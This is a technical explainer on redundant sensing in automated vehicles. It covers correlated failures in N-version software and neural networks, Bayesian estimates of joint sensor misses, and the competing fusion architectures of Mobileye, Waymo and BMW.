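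Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. Their programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, while large control systems can have millions. The experiment still showed that keeping programmers apart doesn't ensure that their programs fail independently.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on what they described as the student programmers' casual development process and inadequate testing. They also cited a UCLA experiment in which testers removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

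In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on an average of only 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than in any of the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, because the students had already tested their own programs. They also argued that counting identical faults was irrelevant, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had published no test of whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict.

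The reply is more persuasive when it points out that other researchers got the same result. A NASA-led group ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The group included one of the critics and used a development method closely related to the one used at UCLA. A better process may well reduce shared failures, but the critics had no experiment showing that it eliminated them.

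Another objection concerned what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most programs make similar errors, because programs that make different errors will disagree and reveal the problem. This argument is reasonable for programs that calculate numbers but less reassuring for a vehicle, because two channels that miss a pedestrian both wrongly report an empty road, whatever caused each miss.

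### How much diversity still gains

Dependence between failures reduces the benefit of redundancy but does not eliminate it. In the 27-program experiment, single programs failed on average 700 times in a million. Groups of three with majority voting failed about 40 times in a million, roughly 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once in a million. In the NASA experiment, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate by a factor of 30, from 0.006 to 0.0002.

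Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), reviewed this experiment and a later study of a programming competition with thousands of entrants. They conclude that, on average, diverse systems fail 10 to 100 times less often than single ones. They recommend diversity for automated vehicles, but say that designers shouldn't assume independence and should estimate correlation from experimental data where possible.

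This holds only on average. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the three-program groups in the 1986 data were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A regulator has to approve one particular system, which could be one of the less reliable combinations.

The benefit can also change after approval. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that sorted computer traffic into normal activity and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test items that it had previously classified correctly. If an update had a similar effect on a vehicle's camera software, the camera could miss fewer objects overall but more of those that the lidar tends to miss, which would raise the covariance. Bloomfield and colleagues didn't test this in a vehicle, but their result is a good reason to measure joint misses again after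 every update.

Sensors that work on different physical principles give a vehicle diversity that the 27 programs lacked, because those programs all received the same data. Littlewood and colleagues accept that this reduces shared physical failures, but they argue that it doesn't guarantee independence from design mistakes in the processing. Engineers can misunderstand how pedestrians behave whichever sensor they are working on. Possenti and colleagues point out that sensor fusion often relies on the implicit assumption that sensors degrade independently, which software and calibration faults can violate.

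The expense of writing several programs used to be a major obstacle to this kind of redundancy. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes renewed experiments now that language models make programs much cheaper to produce. The programs can still share mistakes, particularly if the same model writes them all.

### Redundant neural networks

Modern vehicles mostly detect objects with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested whether such networks make independent errors. They used small networks and simple images, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they varied one possible source of diversity at a time.

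The measure was the correlation of errors, ρ, which is 0 if two networks' errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same images. For two networks with the same small error rate p:

P(both fail) ≈ ρ × p + p²

This has almost the same form as the beta-factor formula, with ρ in place of β. The correlation in the fog example is only about 0.09, which many people would call weak, but it makes joint misses 83 times more common than they would be if the sensors failed independently. For a rare failure, even a correlation of 0.01 can add more to the joint probability than the p² term does.

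The first tests used pairs of networks that classified handwritten letters or small color photographs of animals and vehicles. When both networks were trained on the same images, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Giving the networks different structures or starting values barely changed these figures. Training them on separate images reduced the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs.

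Gottschalk and colleagues then trained pairs of networks with a penalty for making the same errors. A strong penalty pushed the correlation for letters below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from more than 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty reduced the correlation only to about 0.5 but raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Using different views of the same object reduced the correlation between networks' errors more than using different networks did. When five networks each received an image of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, their errors had an average correlation of about 0.25. This test is the closest to a vehicle with several sensors, although five views of a digit are much more alike than a camera image and a radar echo. The errors of networks for real sensors could therefore be less correlated, but the experiments don't show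 by how much.

Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by how confident the two networks were and found that errors were almost perfectly correlated among the images with the highest confidence. The few errors in that group may come from images that were mislabeled or looked exactly like something else. Still, confident agreement between two networks in a vehicle is weaker evidence than it seems if both learned from similar data.

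More recent work counts misses on driving data. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) records whether camera software, lidar software or both detected each of about 400,000 objects in recordings from three sets of sensors. It then maps how reliable each sensor is at each position around the vehicle. The overall shares of detected objects depend on how good the software is, but the relative pattern held for software of widely differing quality.

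The covariance formula requires records like these because they show which objects both channels missed. The database doesn't yet include radar, so it can't show how often radar would have detected those objects. People also usually label driving recordings from the camera and lidar data, so an object that is invisible in both may never be counted. The joint miss rate would then look lower than it is.

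### Bayesian networks and the stationary-object problem

Real driving has far more conditions than clear weather and fog, and a table of every combination would soon be too large to fill in. BMW's method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it influences. Each node has a probability distribution that depends only on the nodes with arrows leading into it. For quantities X₁ to Xₙ, the probability of any combination is the product:

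P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | its causes) × … × P(Xₙ | its causes)

The vertical bar means "given". Engineers can estimate each factor from a separate, fairly small data set, so they never need one that records every quantity at once.

Werling and colleagues give the example of a stationary object, such as a broken-down car. Radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing still objects from the background, so both are more likely to miss one. In a Bayesian network, a node for whether the object is moving has arrows to two other nodes, one for a radar miss and one for a lidar miss. The joint miss rate is then:

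P(both miss) = P(moving) × P(radar misses | moving) × P(lidar misses | moving) + P(still) × P(radar misses | still) × P(lidar misses | still)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of the objects in the vehicle's path are stationary, and that each channel misses 1 in 1,000 moving objects and 1 in 50 stationary ones. Each channel then misses 0.29% of objects overall. If the channels failed independently, both would miss the same object about 8 times in a million. The network gives about 41 in a million, nearly all of them stationary objects. Among stationary objects alone, both channels miss 1 in 2,500.

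The fog calculation also applies to radar and lidar here, with movement in place of weather. The two sensors complement each other well in darkness but poorly in this case, so whether two sensors are diverse depends on the object as well as the weather.

Bayesian networks can also include dependencies outside the sensors. Rain shortens the distance at which a vehicle detects an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so the vehicle tends to need the longest stopping distances when it has the least warning. An engineer who modeled detection and braking separately would underestimate the risk, even if both models were accurate.

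The method works only if engineers include the shared cause among the factors they test. BMW's engineers start with experts' lists of possible influences and then test them on a track. Werling and colleagues use a simulated example to show why the choice of tests matters. In 100 runs that changed one factor at a time, the angle of the obstructing vehicle seemed to have no effect on detection. Another 96 runs, which covered every combination of high and low values, showed that the angle did affect detection and that its effect depended on speed. Werling and colleagues also advise including a factor with a weak effect if it influences several channels, because even a small shared effect can matter for joint misses.

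The same design trains the camera, lidar and radar channels on separate data, which fits the finding that separate data reduced the correlation between neural networks much more than different structures did. Separate data doesn't remove shared difficulties such as stationary objects, so the estimate still needs the Bayesian network.

### Why road testing can't prove a very low joint failure rate

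Counting joint misses on the road works well for finding severe dependence, and it avoids the uncertain assumptions behind the formulas. With the miss rates in the fog example, 100,000 encounters in typical weather would include about 10 joint misses, compared with about 0.1 if the sensors failed independently. A test program of that size would be enough to reject the assumption of independence.

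Proving that joint misses are very rare is much harder. If the true rate is p, the chance of N encounters without a joint miss is about exp(−Np). This falls to 5% when N is about 3/p, so 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million encounters with no joint misses, and 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million. The encounters also have to be representative. At the clear-weather rates in the fog example, 3 million encounters in clear weather would probably include no joint misses, but they would not show how often both sensors miss in fog.

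Some dangerous situations are too rare for direct testing to be practical. Werling and colleagues set a preliminary limit of 5 failures in 10 million for avoiding a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. Confirming that limit directly would take about 2 million successful trials. They consider this infeasible on public roads, where the situation is so rare, and far too slow and expensive on a test track.

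Testing each channel separately and multiplying the results takes much less data, but it also requires proof that the correlation between their misses is low. Suppose each channel misses 1 object in 1,000 and the target for both missing it is around 1 in a million. The correlation can then be no more than about 0.001. Showing this takes roughly 3 to 4 million encounters, because the uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. Gottschalk and colleagues found that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for software at extremely low failure rates.

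Whole-vehicle crash statistics have the same difficulty. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate from German figures for 2019 that human drivers cover at least 250 million kilometers for each death they cause. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle is no worse would take about 750 million kilometers without a fatal crash. Waymo's 200 million miles (about 320 million kilometers) are less than half that distance. They provide a great deal of evidence about common crashes, but fatal crashes are rarer, and joint sensor misses cause only some of them. A joint miss may also leave no sign in the crash record, because a vehicle can drive past an undetected pedestrian without hitting anyone.

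Software updates make the problem harder. As a cautious rule, Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating newly corrected software as a new program and counting only the failure-free operation since the last change. A fleet that gets new software every few weeks would never accumulate enough kilometers under this rule. The rule is probably too strict for a small change to a well-understood system, because earlier driving still provides some evidence. The case for it is stronger after engineers retrain a neural network, because retraining can change which objects the network misses.

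## Ways of combining the sensors, and how much independence each keeps

The stage at which the software merges data from two sensors affects how often both miss the same pedestrian. After the merge, one software mistake can make the vehicle ignore something that every sensor picked up. But merging early lets the software combine signals that would be too weak to act on separately.

Designers can merge all the data inside one neural network, detect objects separately with each sensor and merge the detections, or build two complete channels that can each drive safely alone.

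### One neural network for all the sensors

In joint fusion, a single neural network receives data from every sensor. Camera pixels, lidar points and radar echoes differ greatly in form, so the network can have a separate encoder for each type of sensor. An encoder converts raw measurements into features, which are lists of numbers the network has learned to calculate because they help with its task. Most features have no simple meaning to a person.

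The network then combines the features. Two common methods are to add them together or to join them into one longer list, according to *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025). Later layers use the result to identify and locate objects.

During training, software compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts every layer, including the encoders, to reduce the error. The camera encoder therefore learns to supply whatever is most useful when lidar and radar data are also available. This improves the combined result, but the camera encoder may never learn to supply enough information on its own.

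Waymo uses joint fusion. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a Sensor Fusion Encoder that merges camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces learned features and a list of recognizable objects. A separate vision-language model, which can relate images to general knowledge, uses camera data to interpret unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the system to turn around if a vehicle is on fire ahead, even though the lane is clear. Both components feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path.

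Waymo distinguishes this design from a "pure end-to-end" system, which turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such systems can't meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Waymo adds a validation layer, a separate AI-based system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

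The validation layer should catch many bad plans, but it probably helps less with missed objects. According to Waymo's 2025 post, the list of objects makes safety checks possible, and the decoder itself supplies signals for validating the path. If the layer relies on that list, its check will also omit any pedestrian the fusion encoder missed. Neither of Waymo's posts describes separate sensing for the layer.

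Adding separate sensing would have limited benefit. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares designs that add one simplified safety model of the surroundings to the main model. The safety model can expose an error in the main model only if it doesn't make the same error at the same time.

### Separate detections, merged afterwards

In the second design, each sensor has its own detection software, which reports each object's position and an estimate of how uncertain that position is. Another program merges the reports.

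Suppose the camera software reports a car 52 meters ahead with a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 2 meters. The lidar software reports a car at 50 meters with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. The program first has to decide whether these are the same car, a step called association. One way is to divide the gap between the two positions by the error expected in that gap:

mismatch = |x₁ − x₂| ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

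Here x₁ and x₂ are the positions and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. The gap is 2 meters and the expected error about 2.06 meters, so the mismatch is about 1. If the threshold is 3, the program treats the two reports as one car. On a busy street there are many possible pairs, and the program usually picks the set of pairs with the smallest total mismatch.

The program then averages the two positions, giving more weight to the more precise one. The standard method weights each by the inverse of its variance, which is the standard deviation squared:

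merged position = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

merged variance = 1 ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The camera gets a weight of 0.25 and the lidar a weight of 4, so the lidar has 94% of the influence. The merged position is 50.1 meters, with a standard deviation of 0.49 meters. The camera barely improves the distance estimate, but it may have shown that the object is a car.

A Kalman filter repeats this kind of calculation as new readings arrive, using the car's estimated speed to predict its next position. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, point out that uncertainties from such filters can set the weights, so each source's influence can change over time. If the lidar software reports more uncertainty in fog, for instance, its output will have less weight in the merged estimate.

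The formula assumes that the two sensors' errors are unrelated. If each sensor has a standard deviation of 1 meter, the formula gives 0.71 meters for the merged estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true value is 0.87 meters, so the vehicle will underestimate the uncertainty. Averaging also cannot remove a calibration or timing error that consistently shifts a sensor's readings.

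Association can also fail. If the camera software had put the car at 62 meters, the mismatch would have been nearly 6, and the program would have recorded two cars, each detected by only one sensor. A rule that requires two sensors to confirm an object would then discard both.

Separate detection keeps more independence than joint fusion, because a software error in the camera detector can't directly corrupt the lidar detections. But the association and tracking programs are still shared, so an error in either affects the detections from every sensor.

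### Complete channels and the arithmetic of voting

The third design keeps two channels separate up to the driving decision. Each channel has its own sensors, builds its own picture of the surroundings and could drive safely without the other. The vehicle then needs a rule for what to do when the channels disagree.

Suppose each channel misses 1% of real obstacles and also raises a false alarm in 1% of the cases where the road is clear. If the channels err independently, the results are:

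| Brake when | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel detects an obstacle | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two does | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two do | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If the vehicle brakes when either channel detects an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both channels do, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either one. If it brakes only when both channels detect an obstacle, it brakes falsely only when both give a false alarm, but it misses every obstacle that either one misses. With two channels, designers can reduce one kind of error only by nearly doubling the other.

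Adding a third channel and taking the majority result reduces both misses and false alarms. If each channel errs independently at a rate p, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.0298% for either kind of error when p is 1%. Shared causes quickly reduce this benefit. If a tenth of each channel's misses come from a cause that makes all three miss, the miss rate rises to about 0.12%, four times as high.

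Whether to accept the extra false alarms depends on how dangerous needless braking is. Weast (2020) argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that it makes the ride uncomfortable but won't cause a crash if other drivers keep a safe distance. However, many drivers don't, and at one decision a minute, a false-alarm rate of 1.99% would mean more than one needless stop an hour. The BMW framework described by Werling and colleagues is more convincing because it treats unnecessary hard braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement.

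### Mobileye's case for separate channels

Mobileye splits its sensors into two channels, one with cameras and the other with radars and lidars. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two fleets of development vehicles, one driving with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar. In the finished vehicle, the radar-lidar channel backs up the camera channel. The company can also sell the camera channel separately as a driver-assistance system, a commercial advantage unrelated to redundancy.

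In the 2020 post, Weast, who worked at Intel when it owned Mobileye, argues that the sensors on most multi-sensor vehicles are complementary rather than redundant. If a vehicle relies on the camera for one part of a single picture of its surroundings and on lidar for another, losing either sensor leaves a gap. He gives the examples of mud on a camera lens and a radar confused by metal plates in the road. He thinks a system designed to rely on all its sensors probably couldn't cope with such problems.

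Mobileye also argues from probability. Weast assumes that each of the two channels averages 10,000 hours between sensing failures that could cause a crash. Multiplying the two figures gives 100 million hours between failures of both. He calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but his own estimate of about 50,000 hours between injury crashes for humans makes the ratio about 2,000.

The multiplication has a larger problem. Ten thousand hours times ten thousand hours is 100 million square hours, so the calculation needs a period within which two failures count as simultaneous. Weast's result corresponds to one hour. More generally, if each channel fails at a rate of λ per hour and stays failed for τ hours, both are down together at a rate of about:

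2 × λ² × τ

With Weast's failure rate and failures that last one second, both channels are down at the same time about once in 180 billion hours. If a failed channel goes unnoticed for 100 hours of driving, this happens about once in 500,000 hours. Two channels therefore need prompt fault detection to come close to the advertised figure.

Both results still depend on the assumption of independence. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. The comparison is fair for software faults, but a single external condition can still affect both phones, as when they lose signal in the same tunnel.

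Mobileye's early mathematics was more careful than its slogans. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed two-out-of-three voting among separately engineered sensing systems and allowed for some dependence. If any two systems fail together at most c times as often as they would by chance, the voting system fails at a rate of no more than:

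3 × c × p²

For systems that each fail 1 time in 1,000, the limit is 3 in a million if c is 1. In the fog example earlier, joint misses were 83 times as common as chance would predict, and setting c to 83 raises the limit to 249 in a million. At that limit, the design still fails only about a quarter as often as a single system, compared with about 1/333 as often when c is 1.

Mobileye's argument about testing relies on the same multiplication. According to its *True Redundancy*, validating each software update to a jointly fused system would require hundreds of millions of hours of data, while separate channels need only tens of thousands. Tens of thousands of hours is reasonable for showing that one channel goes 10,000 hours between failures, since 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free hours. But that much data doesn't show that the channels fail independently, and proving independence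 takes about as much data as testing the whole vehicle.

### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Voting works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake. It fails when three systems each give a different position for the edge of the lane, because there is no majority. In 2024, Mobileye presented a scheme for such cases called Primary-Guardian-Fallback.

The Primary system produces an answer, such as the lane's position or a path to drive, and the Guardian only checks whether that answer is valid. If it passes, the vehicle uses it. Otherwise the vehicle uses the Fallback's own answer. Mobileye explains that for a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as two-out-of-three voting. If the camera and radar agree on whether to brake, the vehicle follows their shared answer, and if they disagree, it uses the lidar's.

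Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state that if each system fails independently with a probability of at most ε, the combination fails at a rate proportional to ε². The reason is that a single failure is never enough. The vehicle gets a wrong answer in these cases:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it.
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it, and the Fallback is wrong too.
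- The Primary is right, but the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback is wrong.

Each case needs at least two failures, and the total failure probability is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for voting. If each system fails 1 time in 1,000, the combination fails about 3 times in a million.

The scheme needs three independent systems, but Mobileye's vehicle has two independent groups of sensors, so two of the systems must share a type of sensor unless the radars and lidars are separated. If the Primary and the Guardian both used cameras, low sun could mislead the Primary and prevent the Guardian from detecting the error.

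Mobileye bases its safety case on both average failure rates and the removal of "unreasonable risk". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) add the second requirement in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* because a system could match human crash statistics and still do something reckless. They describe the method in a paper with Moran Molnar, Ilai Granot and Almog Shany, which *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarizes.

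### Waymo's case for joint fusion

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, described the opposite approach on the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026. Each type of sensor has an encoder, and all the encoders feed one system that forms a joint view of the surroundings, instead of cameras, lidar and radar producing separate estimates that are then compared. Every sensor is noisy, and in fog or darkness the system uses whatever information each still provides rather than switching from one sensor to another.

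The advantage is that weak evidence can add up. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pedestrian is standing in a dark gap between two parked vans. The camera, lidar and radar each pick up a faint signal that is ten times as likely if someone is there as if the gap is empty. One signal raises the probability to about 9%, two raise it to 50%, and all three raise it to 91%, provided their noise is unrelated. If each sensor's software reported only objects with a probability above 50%, none would report the pedestrian, and no voting rule could recover the detection from those reports.

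Dolgov described a case like this in San Francisco. A Waymo vehicle was edging around a stopped bus when it detected a pedestrian on the far side, slowed down and moved wider. The pedestrian then walked out from behind the bus. Dolgov at first suspected noise or coincidence, since neither cameras nor radar could see through the bus. But pulses from the lidars at the vehicle's edges had passed under the bus and returned a very faint trace of moving feet.

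The story shows how much a learned system can get from weak data. It less clearly supports merging different sensors, because all the useful evidence in Dolgov's account came from lidar. A separate lidar channel with an equally good network might also have found the pedestrian.

Speed also matters. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dolgov says that milliseconds count when something appears from behind a parked car. Waymo's fusion encoder is built for fast reactions. A design that waits for a second sensor to confirm each object could react more slowly.

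Mobileye's best argument against Waymo is what Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz call the shortcut learning problem. A network trained on all the sensors at once may learn to use the easy ones and neglect the hard one. They illustrate this with a made-up task in which the right answer is either +1 or −1. Radar and lidar each give the answer directly, with an error rate of ε. The camera is just as accurate, but the network must multiply three inputs together to get the camera's answer, which is much harder to learn.

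Training the three sensors' networks separately and taking a majority vote reduces the error rate to about 3ε². According to the paper, joint training leaves the error rate at ε for about 1/ε times as long as the camera alone would take to learn. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the joint network makes 1,000 errors per million, compared with 3 for voting, and stays at that rate for about 1,000 times the camera's training time.

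The network gets stuck because training rarely rewards it for using the camera. Radar and lidar agree on 99.8% of the examples and are almost always right when they do, so the camera can help only with the other 0.2%.

Mobileye chose this task to make the problem severe, and a network can get some use from real camera images without first solving a puzzle. In its slides, Mobileye also classes both Waymo's software and its own as compound systems, and directs its criticism of end-to-end learning mainly at Tesla. But *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* reports that unbalanced training can, in practice, make a fused network perform worse than a network with a single sensor.

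Shashua has said that a vehicle with low-level fusion must stop driving immediately if one of its sensing systems fails. Waymo's best reply is an incident that Dolgov describes in TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. A Waymo vehicle caught a tree branch in its wipers, the branch covered a camera lens, and the vehicle drove itself back to the depot. One blocked camera among many is a much milder test than losing every camera, but the incident shows that joint fusion can tolerate some losses.

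Waymo's driving record is better evidence than a probability calculation that assumes independence. It shows that a jointly fused system can drive well enough to carry passengers on a large scale. Nobody has run the two designs on the same roads with the same sensors, so the record doesn't show whether separate channels would have missed fewer pedestrians.

### A vehicle that uses both

BMW's Level 3 system uses both fused and independent sensor channels. Werling and colleagues describe a "comfort channel" that fuses all the sensors and handles ordinary driving. Separate camera, lidar and radar channels run alongside it, each tracking objects independently and checking whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If at least two of these separate channels detect a violation, the vehicle switches to a safe fallback path.

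The comfort channel can use weak evidence from every sensor because it isn't mainly responsible for safety. The separate channels can be simple because they don't have to make the ride comfortable. They can still brake when the fused network makes an error, and a false alarm from just one of them doesn't stop the car.

BMW had to develop all three sensor channels to the full safety grade, even though they are redundant. ISO 26262 lets designers build redundant parts to a lower grade only if each part could meet the original requirement alone, and no single sensor channel is reliable enough for that.

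### Tasks that only one type of sensor can do

Two-out-of-three voting suits BMW's system partly because its job is narrow. In a motorway traffic jam, the main danger is hitting something ahead, and cameras, lidar and radar can all detect objects there. City driving includes tasks that some of these sensors can't do.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* credits Cassel and colleagues (2020) with a formal account of "incomplete redundancy", in which each sensor provides a different part of the information that driving requires and none provides all of it. If the lidars fail, cameras and radar can still measure distances, though less precisely, but no other sensor can replace the cameras for reading traffic lights.

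This limits Mobileye's claim that each of its channels senses everything. Neither of its posts on the design explains how radar and lidar would tell whether a traffic light is red or green. Information from outside the vehicle could help, such as a traffic light that transmits its state by radio, an example given by Cheng and colleagues. A vehicle that depended on this would need such lights wherever it drove. Without them, a vehicle using only the radar-lidar channel could still detect crossing traffic or stop before the junction, but it couldn't drive normally through a city.

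Even a few tasks that only one channel can do can dominate the overall failure rate. Suppose the camera channel and the radar-lidar channel each fail independently on 1 decision in 1,000, so both fail together on 1 in a million. If 1% of decisions depend on color, which only the camera channel can detect, those decisions add 10 failures per million. The total is then about 11 per million instead of 1, and improving the radar-lidar channel would hardly change it. More cameras with overlapping views would help against a cracked lens, but less against low sun.

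*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* turns this idea into a design check. It scores each sensor's contribution to a capability, q, from 0 to 1 and combines the scores as:

combined score = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

A camera that contributes 0.8 and a lidar that contributes 0.5 together give 1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.5) = 0.9. Losing the camera leaves 0.5, so the design fails the check if the task needs 0.6. The paper uses this formula only to represent diminishing returns, although it looks like a probability calculation for independent sensors, and says that designers must model shared causes separately.

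The check also runs for each region around the vehicle, since a car with a working lidar at the front may still have nothing to cover its left rear corner. The capabilities required also depend on what the vehicle has to do after a failure, because stopping safely needs fewer of them than finishing the trip. In the paper's example, which used an invented vehicle, only removing parts offered few savings. Moving sensors and combining functions produced more designs that passed, and the best of them cut the modeled cost by 5.55%.

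### Training a network to work without a sensor

A jointly fused network can produce large errors when a sensor fails. In the earlier example of the car at 50 meters, suppose a very simple network has learned to give the lidar reading 94% of the weight and the camera reading 6%. If the lidar fails and its input drops to zero, the network's estimate is just 6% of the camera's 52 meters, or about 3 meters, and the vehicle brakes hard for a car that is still 50 meters away. Real networks are far more complicated, but they too can learn to depend on an input that was always present during training.

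A common remedy is to remove sensors at random during training, which is often called sensor dropout or modality dropout. The software blanks the data from one or more sensors in some training examples but leaves the correct answers unchanged, so the network has to learn to produce them from the remaining data. It usually helps to give the network a signal showing which sensors are missing, so that it doesn't mistake a blank lidar scan for an empty road.

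If the software blanks each of the three sensor types 10% of the time, independently, 72.9% of training examples include all three, 24.3% include two and 2.7% include only one. Blanking sensors more often prepares the network better for failures, but it leaves fewer examples with all three and can lower accuracy when every sensor works.

Sensor dropout also partly addresses shortcut learning. In Mobileye's made-up task, the camera can help with only 0.2% of the examples. Blanking radar and lidar together in 5% of the examples would make the camera the only source of the answer in 25 times as many.

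Training should blank sensors in the combinations that fail together in practice. If it blanks each sensor independently in 10% of examples, the network receives radar alone in only 0.9% of them, but thick fog can leave a vehicle with little more than radar for an entire trip. Training should therefore often blank cameras and lidar together.

To measure whether the training worked, researchers can score a detector on a set of recorded scenes, then score the detector again on the same scenes with one sensor's data blanked or corrupted. The drop in score can mislead, because a detector that makes little use of its camera will score almost as well without it. Comparing the fused detector with one trained from the start on only the remaining sensors is more informative. If the fused detector does worse than the other after a failure, its training has made it too dependent on the sensor it lost.

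The simulated fog drives described earlier instead compared detectors trained with and without radar. They don't show what would happen to the three-sensor detector if its radar failed on the road, because the two-sensor detector had never learned to rely on radar.

Corrupted data is often harder to handle than missing data. Software can easily detect that a dead lidar has stopped sending data, but a lidar in fog keeps sending points, some of them from droplets, in the same format as points from a real car. Blanking the lidar in training doesn't prepare a network for this, so the training data also needs realistic fog, dirt and glare. Such data can help a great deal, as foggy images did for the camera detector in those simulations.

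## How a vehicle detects a faulty, dirty or blinded sensor

A vehicle can easily detect that a sensor has stopped sending data. Faults are harder to detect when the data still look normal but are wrong, as when a camera's mount has bent by a degree or a lidar's laser has lost half its power. No single check finds all of these faults, so vehicles need several.

### Heartbeats and self-tests

The vehicle's computer can tell that a sensor has stopped sending data by checking for a heartbeat, a message that each sensor sends at fixed intervals. For a camera that takes 10 images a second, the images can serve as the heartbeat. If the computer raises an alarm after three missing images, the check takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 25 meters per second (90 km/h) travels 7.5 meters. Messages can also carry a timestamp, a counter and a checksum, a number calculated from the data. The computer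 repeats the calculation, and a different result means that the data changed on the way.

A frozen camera can pass all these checks if the fault occurs before the stage that adds the counter to each image, because the same image then keeps arriving under new numbers. Electronic noise makes any two real images differ slightly, even in a parked car, so the computer can catch this fault by looking for images that match exactly.

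In a self-test, a sensor checks its own parts. A lidar can use a small light detector to measure the strength of each outgoing pulse, and a radar can feed a known signal into its receiver to test the amplifier. Some camera chips can produce a test pattern for the computer to compare with a stored copy. These tests are suited to detecting several of the hardware faults that Possenti and colleagues list, including loss of laser power, worn scanning parts and weakened radar amplifiers. They also show which part has failed.

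A self-test can detect faults only in the circuit it measures. The camera's chip generates the test pattern, so the pattern looks perfect even if the lens in front of the chip has cracked.

### Finding dirt and washing it off

Dirt on a camera's cover stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past. Software can divide each image into blocks and measure how detailed each block is and how much it changes as the vehicle drives. A block that stays blurred for several seconds is probably dirty. A neural network trained on pictures from dirty cameras may need only one image. Either method can produce a map of the clean, smeared and blocked parts of the view, which is more useful than a simple alarm because mud that hides the sky matters less than mud that hides a pedestrian crossing.

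Some clean views also contain little detail, such as when the side of a white truck fills most of the image or an unlit road at night leaves it mostly black, and the software can mistake these for a blocked camera. It can also miss a thin, even film of dirt, which dulls the whole image without leaving a distinct patch.

Dirt on a lidar can produce a strong echo from almost no distance and weaken the echoes from everything behind it. Software can therefore look for very close echoes and for directions with fewer points than usual. But an open field also returns few points, and a mud-covered radar on an empty desert highway may detect about as much as a clean one. The road just in front of the vehicle is a better reference for lidar because it is nearly always there, although a wet road can reflect the pulses away from the sensor.

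When the software detects what looks like dirt, the vehicle can spray the sensor cover with washer fluid, blow it dry or wipe it. Heaters can clear ice and condensation. The software then repeats the check. If washing cleared the view, the cause was dirt. If it didn't, the cause may be fog, damage or something the washer can't remove.

Washing a sensor briefly blinds it, so the vehicle shouldn't simultaneously wash two sensors that back each other up. Radar covers also need drying, because standing water can weaken the signal more than mud does.

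Washer fluid also runs out. Waymo's Ojai has 17 cameras and lidars. If washing each sensor took 20 milliliters (an invented figure), washing all of them once would use 0.34 liters. On a slushy road where they all needed washing every five minutes, a 5-liter tank would last a little over an hour.

A washer cannot reach moisture inside the sensor housing. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that condensation forms between the lens and the outer cover of some Tesla cameras, and that Tesla's software sometimes fails to detect it.

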